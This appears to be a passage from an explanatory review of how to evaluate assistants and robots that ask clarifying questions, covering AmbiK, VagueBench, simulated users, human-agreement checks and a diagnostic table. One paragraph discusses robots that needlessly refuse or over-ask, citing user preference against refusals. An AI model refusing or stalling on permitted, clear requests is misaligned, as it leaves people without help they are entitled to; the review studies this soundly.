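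This division makes a single accuracy score misleading. Only 420 of the 2,000 instructions definitely call for a question. If asking counts as wrong for the rest, an assistant that never asks scores 79 percent and one that always asks scores 21 percent, though neither has understood the instructions. The evaluator should report how often the assistant asks a question for each of the three types and for the clear versions.

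Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, two other conformal methods and two simpler methods on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. All five methods struggled. The researchers conclude that a language model's probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty, which would also affect an entropy rule that uses them. These models are several generations old, so the problem may not remain in newer ones, and a builder would need to rerun the test to find out.

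AmbiK gives a suitable question and answer for each ambiguous instruction, but the tests didn't score the wording of the robot's questions. AmbiK also doesn't take earlier encounters into account. If the user has just asked for the ceramic cup and then says "Put the cup on the kitchen table", "the cup" still counts as ambiguous whenever the scene has several cups. An assistant that sensibly relied on its memory would lose points, so AmbiK isn't suitable for testing memory.

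### VagueBench: short instructions that are still clear

The ambiguous instructions in AmbiK average 21 words, and the clear ones average 26. An assistant could therefore do better than chance by asking whenever an instruction is short. A fair test also needs short instructions that are clear.

*VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,303 pairs of this kind. It uses the term "ambient context illusion" for an agent's failure on a task when the instruction omits unnecessary details. For example, "Heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread". Three annotators had to agree that each shortened instruction still described the same task and had only one reading. Despite its name, the benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can infer hidden wishes or decide when to ask.

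The models worked in simulated homes. The table gives percentages, and an empty plan means that the model proposed no usable steps.

| Model | Success, full instruction | Success, shortened | Empty plans, full | Empty plans, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 39.5 | 10.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5 | 28.4 | 10.7 | 18.0 |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4 | 29.9 | 15.4 | 21.6 |

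Qwen2.5-VL-72B ranked second with full instructions but last with shortened ones. People at home tend to give short instructions, so choosing a model for them by its ranking on detailed instructions may lead to the wrong choice. In 270 trials with a real robot arm running Qwen2.5-VL-72B, shortening the instructions reduced the success rate from 78 to 46 percent.

Some of the shortened instructions seem less clear than the benchmark requires. "Put the cup back" makes sense only if the robot knows where the cup was. In one of the robot tests, "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" became "put the earphones on the table", which leaves out how many there are and where to find them. Part of the drop may come from cases like these.

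Qu and colleagues also argue that larger models depend more on unnecessary detail. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the success rate fell by 4 percent of its original level for the model with 3 billion parameters, 11 percent for the one with 32 billion and 35 percent for the one with 72 billion. But the smallest model originally succeeded in only 1.9 percent of tasks, so its success rate had little room to fall. A comparison between the two larger models is weak evidence for a general rule.

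Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-72B to focus on the target object and its final state, and not to assume missing details, reduced the relative drop in success from 35 to 11 percent. It also lowered success on full instructions from 43.5 to 40 percent. A builder would need to know how fully users state their instructions before deciding whether to add the prompt.

The two benchmarks are more useful together when testing an assistant that can ask questions. It should ask which mug to use, but heat the bread without asking how. If it asks equally often in both cases, it is probably reacting to the length of the instruction. Asking more questions won't help if it fails to heat the bread.

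### What a simulated user leaves out

Most simulated users reply at once and know exactly what they want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instruct theirs to answer in one sentence and to say "That is irrelevant" when its background information doesn't cover the question. The assistant can then drop the topic. But a real person who has never thought about how to cut the toast may pick an answer anyway, and the assistant then remembers a preference they don't have.

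A simulated user may also share a language model with another part of the test. In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini both plays the user and judges the final answers. If it tends to accept a certain kind of answer as the user, it may also reward that kind of answer as the judge. The assistant may share the simulated user's associations too, so an evaluator should repeat the test with at least one unrelated model as the user.

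Simulated users don't tire of questions unless the test includes fatigue, as HA-Desire does. Suppose a person gives a useful answer to the first question, and each further question is 90% as likely as the one before to get a useful answer. An assistant that asks two questions gets 1.9 useful answers on average. One that asks 22 gets only about nine, while a tireless simulated user would give it 22. Tests without fatigue therefore favour assistants that ask a lot.

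Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested assistants with a version of their user that brushed off between 30 and 90 percent of questions. As that share rose, ReAct's answers became less accurate, while the accuracy of REVOIR and its entropy-reducing variant stayed largely steady. However, the user brushed off questions at random, so an assistant was no more likely to be brushed off on its eleventh question than on its first.

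### Checking the simulated user against people

In the same study, members of a university read logged conversations and judged whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. The table compares their verdicts with the simulated user's.

| | Simulated user satisfied | Simulated user not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Person satisfied | 64 | 10 |
| Person not satisfied | 7 | 8 |

The simulated user agreed with people in 81 percent of the 89 cases. Accepting every answer would have produced 83 percent agreement, because people were satisfied in 74 cases. People accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user accepted, but rejected only 8 of the 18 that it rejected.

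Each of these rejections leads to a correction, which gives the assistant another chance. Real people might have accepted the answer without correcting it. In six of the disputed cases, people accepted an answer that conflicted with the user's intended meaning. An experiment with this simulated user may therefore make correction look more dependable than it is.

To check the judge, the researchers also had people compare 96 pairs of answers. People rated the two answers equally good in 39 pairs. In the other 57, their preference matched the judge's scores 41 times, or 72 percent. At this level of agreement, small differences in correctness between two methods, like the one between ReAct and REVOIR, are hard to trust.

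Only nine people took part. They read conversations instead of having them, so the study doesn't show whether people would have answered the assistant's questions as the simulated user did. To test that, a builder could give people the same hidden preferences and questions, then compare what the assistant concludes from their answers with what it concludes from the simulated user's. The human ratings of the CLIPS problems are a check on the assistant's inferences rather than on the user's replies.

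### How many questions real people will accept

Little of the evidence comes from people who had to answer an assistant's questions while using it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step. BALI's trial with three people was too small to show how soon questions become annoying.

Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarification made up about 4 percent of spontaneous conversation and 11 percent of interactions where one person instructs another. People evidently expect some questions when they give instructions. These figures are only a rough comparison for an assistant, because people may be more or less patient with a machine than with each other.

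Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. This suggests that needless refusals should carry a substantial penalty, as they do in his loss table. The study doesn't show whether people would rather answer a question or correct a mistake, which is the choice an assistant faces far more often.

A direct test would limit the assistant to zero, one or three questions per request, with the limit chosen at random each day. Over several weeks, researchers would record how many questions people ignore, how long they take to answer, how often they correct the assistant and whether they turn the questions off. A single laboratory session would be too short to show fatigue with the questions, and people may be unusually polite to a robot they have just met.

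Such a test could also penalize the assistant for asking questions. Suppose a user minds answering two questions at every breakfast as much as getting one wrong breakfast in ten. Over ten breakfasts, twenty questions are then as bad as one wrong breakfast, so the penalty for each question should be a twentieth of the penalty for a wrong breakfast.

### From a symptom to its cause

A good first test is to tell the assistant exactly what the user wants. If it still fails, as ADAPT's teacher often did, the problem is its planning or handling, so better questions won't help. For household tasks with a required order, it also helps to score the final result separately from the order of the steps, as Li and colleagues do.

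To test whether a question was useful, the evaluator can return the assistant to the moment after it asked, supply each possible answer in turn, and compare its next actions. Language models vary from run to run, so the evaluator should repeat the same answer several times to see how much the actions change by chance.

The earlier test for overconfidence, which checks how often the assistant is right when it is about 80 percent sure, needs many cases. With fifty cases, we can estimate the true rate only to within about 11 percentage points, which is enough to detect serious overconfidence but not a slight bias.

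| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It asks something the user has already answered | It didn't store or retrieve the answer, or it ignores it | Put the earlier answer in front of the model just before it decides. If it stops asking, the memory is at fault. |
| It confidently fetches the wrong thing | The right goal was missing from its list, or its probabilities are too extreme | Look for the right goal in the log. If it was there, run the 80 percent test. |
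| It asks questions whose answers change nothing | It asks to reduce uncertainty, or training rewarded asking | Supply each possible answer and compare the next actions. |
| It gets a useful answer and acts as if it hadn't | The answer doesn't change its belief, or the planner ignores the belief | Compare the belief before and after the answer, then give the planner the correct goal. |
| It questions short, clear requests | It treats brevity as ambiguity | Compare how often it asks on AmbiK's preference tasks and on VagueBench's shortened ones. |
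| It hardly ever asks | The penalty for asking is too high, or it is overconfident | Set the penalty to zero. If it still doesn't ask, check its probabilities. |
| It asks after the eggs are in the pan | Its rule ignores which steps are hard to undo | Mark the first such step that depends on the answer, and count the questions that come later. |
| It does well in simulation and badly with people | It shares associations with the simulated user, or relies on perfect answers | Change the simulated user's language model, then add fatigue and uncertain replies. |
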